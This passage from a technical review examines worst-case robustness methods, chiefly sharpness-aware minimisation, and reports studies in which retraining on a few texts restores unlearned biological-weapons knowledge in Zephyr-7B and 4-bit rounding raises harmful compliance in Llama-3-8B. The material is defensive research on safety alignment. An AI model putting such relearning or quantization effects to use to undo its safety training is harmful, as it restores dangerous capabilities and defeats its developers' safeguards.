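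*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), which also relies on smoothing noise, reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 0.75. This figure is not directly comparable with SORTNET's 40.39% because the regions differ. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the corners of a box with r = 8/255 lie at a Euclidean distance of 1.74 from its centre. A ball of radius 0.75 contains only boxes with r up to about 3.5/255.

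### Perturbed weights

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) perturbs the quantity that the designer chooses. With ℓ(w) now standing for the average loss over all the training examples, it solves

min over w of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ℓ(w + δ).

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret et al., 2020) introduced a method that chooses weights w to minimise the highest loss within a ball of radius r around them. This is the max-min problem with w as the configuration, the ball as its stability region and minus the loss as its value. The same change δ applies to every example, whereas the opponent in adversarial training can pick a new one for each image. Foret and colleagues wanted networks that do better on new examples, and expected weights in a wide region of low loss to do so more often than weights at the bottom of a narrow dip. Later work used the method to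 protect networks against actual changes to their weights.

With billions of weights, training can afford only a rough answer to the inner problem. For a small δ,

ℓ(w + δ) ≈ ℓ(w) + g·δ,

where g is the gradient of the loss at w. The product g·δ is at most ‖g‖‖δ‖, and it reaches this limit when δ points in the same direction as g. The best δ therefore uses the whole radius in that direction:

δ* = r g/‖g‖, which gives a loss of about ℓ(w) + r‖g‖.

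Each training step computes the gradient at w to find δ*, then computes the gradient at w + δ* and uses it to update w. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

The step gives no lower bound on the worst-case value V(w). The point w + δ* is only one point in the region, so its loss is at most the worst loss, as with an attack. On the two-peak function with r = 0.3, a designer at x = 2.5 would follow the slope down to 2.8, where f is 3.8, and miss the bottom of the valley at 2.64, where f is about 3.64. The estimate r‖g‖ can also be too low. At the top of a smooth peak the gradient is zero, so the estimate is zero at any radius, yet the function 10 − 50(x − 2)² falls by 4.5 within 0.3 of its peak at x = 2.

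Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, add a curvature term, r²λ/2, where λ is the largest curvature of the loss at w. They also estimate the radius of stability, which is how far the weights can move before the loss reaches a threshold τ. Where the gradient is zero, the estimate is √(2(τ − ℓ(w))/λ). They measured λ as 14.95 after standard safety training and 6.25 after their own method, so at equal loss the estimated radius is about 1.5 times as large with their method. This estimate is not a guarantee, because λ describes the curvature only at w, and a guarantee would need an upper bound on the curvature throughout the ball.

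### Language models whose weights change

A language model's weights change after training when operators round them to fewer bits to save memory or when users retrain them on new data. The rounding is an implementation error, like the small errors in a manufactured part's dimensions.

Retraining can undo unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a trained model. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) removed knowledge about biological weapons from the seven-billion-weight model Zephyr-7B, then tried to restore it by training on a few of the removed texts. They compared ordinary unlearning with two robust versions. One minimised the unlearning loss at the worst nearby weights, using the SAM step with r = 0.01, and the other minimised the average loss over random changes to the weights. The table gives the share of hazardous questions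 that the model then got wrong; random guessing among four options would give 0.75.

| Attempt to restore the knowledge | Ordinary | Average over changes | Worst case (SAM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 20 texts, one pass | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 60 texts, one pass | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 20 texts, three passes | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

The worst-case version resisted attacks best, and its accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 0.44 to 0.42. Yet retraining on 60 texts was enough to restore much of the unlearned knowledge. An attacker's retraining can move the weights more than 0.01 from their original values, so even an exact solution of the max-min problem would not have covered these attacks. Increasing the radius tenfold did not help, because it interfered with the unlearning.

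Rounding fits the max-min model better, since it moves each weight by a limited amount. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, measured how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with harmful requests. The rate was 10.7% with the original weights, 21.0% with weights rounded to 4 bits, and 25.7% when the language model's internal signals were also rounded to 4 bits.

The model first received 100 steps of ordinary safety training, which cut the last of these rates to 14.7%. It was then refined by minimising the average loss over random changes to the weights, a max-mean objective, and the rate fell to 12.3%. The refinement took only 13% more time, but its benefit is uncertain because the drop amounts to seven requests on a test of about 300. With only the weights rounded, the rate stayed at 9.0%. Most of the protection came from the ordinary training, which lowered the loss everywhere,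 including at the perturbed weights.

Yang and colleagues used a worst-case objective but let the opponent change only the 1% of neurons most closely tied to safety. Their full method reduced harmful answers on unfamiliar test sets to about 1%, but the perturbation accounted for little of this reduction in a controlled comparison. With the same standard training objective, the rate of harmful answers was 28.8% without perturbations, 26.8% when the opponent could change all the weights and 26.3% when it could change only the selected ones. These tests also used new questions and unperturbed weights, so they are evidence about generalisation, not V(w).

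### Where a ball is the wrong region

A ball is a questionable region even for weights. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but makes a change of 0.01 a tenth as large relative to the first layer and ten times as large relative to the second. For this reason, some variants of SAM adjust the radius to the scale of the weights. For images, Mądry and colleagues regarded the box as a stand-in for visual similarity. Most viewers can't see a one-pixel shift in a photograph, but it can change individual colour values by far more than 8.

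Text fits worst of all, because a small radius in letters or words includes changes of meaning and leaves out most rephrasings. "Take the tablets with food" and "Take the tablets without food" differ by three letters but give opposite instructions, while "How do I reset my password?" and "I can't log in any more" ask for much the same help and share almost no words. Counting edits still makes sense for typing errors, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in limits on steepness, lists a 2025 paper that certifies classifiers against a bounded number of edits. Another option is a ball around the vectors that a language model assigns to words, but most points in such a ball correspond to no text.

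*Beyond Magic Words* (2025) replaces the ball with a "semantic neighborhood of prompts" and searches for a prompt whose neighbours also work well. This is a neighbourhood problem because the perturbation changes the prompt that the designer chooses. When users rephrase their own questions, they perturb the input, as in adversarial training.

V(x) can still be defined when the inputs are text, since θ(x, x′) can mean that x′ is a paraphrase of x. But θ no longer meets the other condition that Brauße and colleagues placed on it, because no solver has a formula for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Robustness to paraphrase can therefore only be tested, and testing has the same limits as an attack. In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) trained language models to forget under worst-case changes to the weights, and also questioned them with paraphrases written by another model.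 They warn that robustness to weight changes does not imply resistance to hostile prompts. Fan and colleagues found that their SAM-trained model resisted such prompts better, but the formula does not guarantee this.
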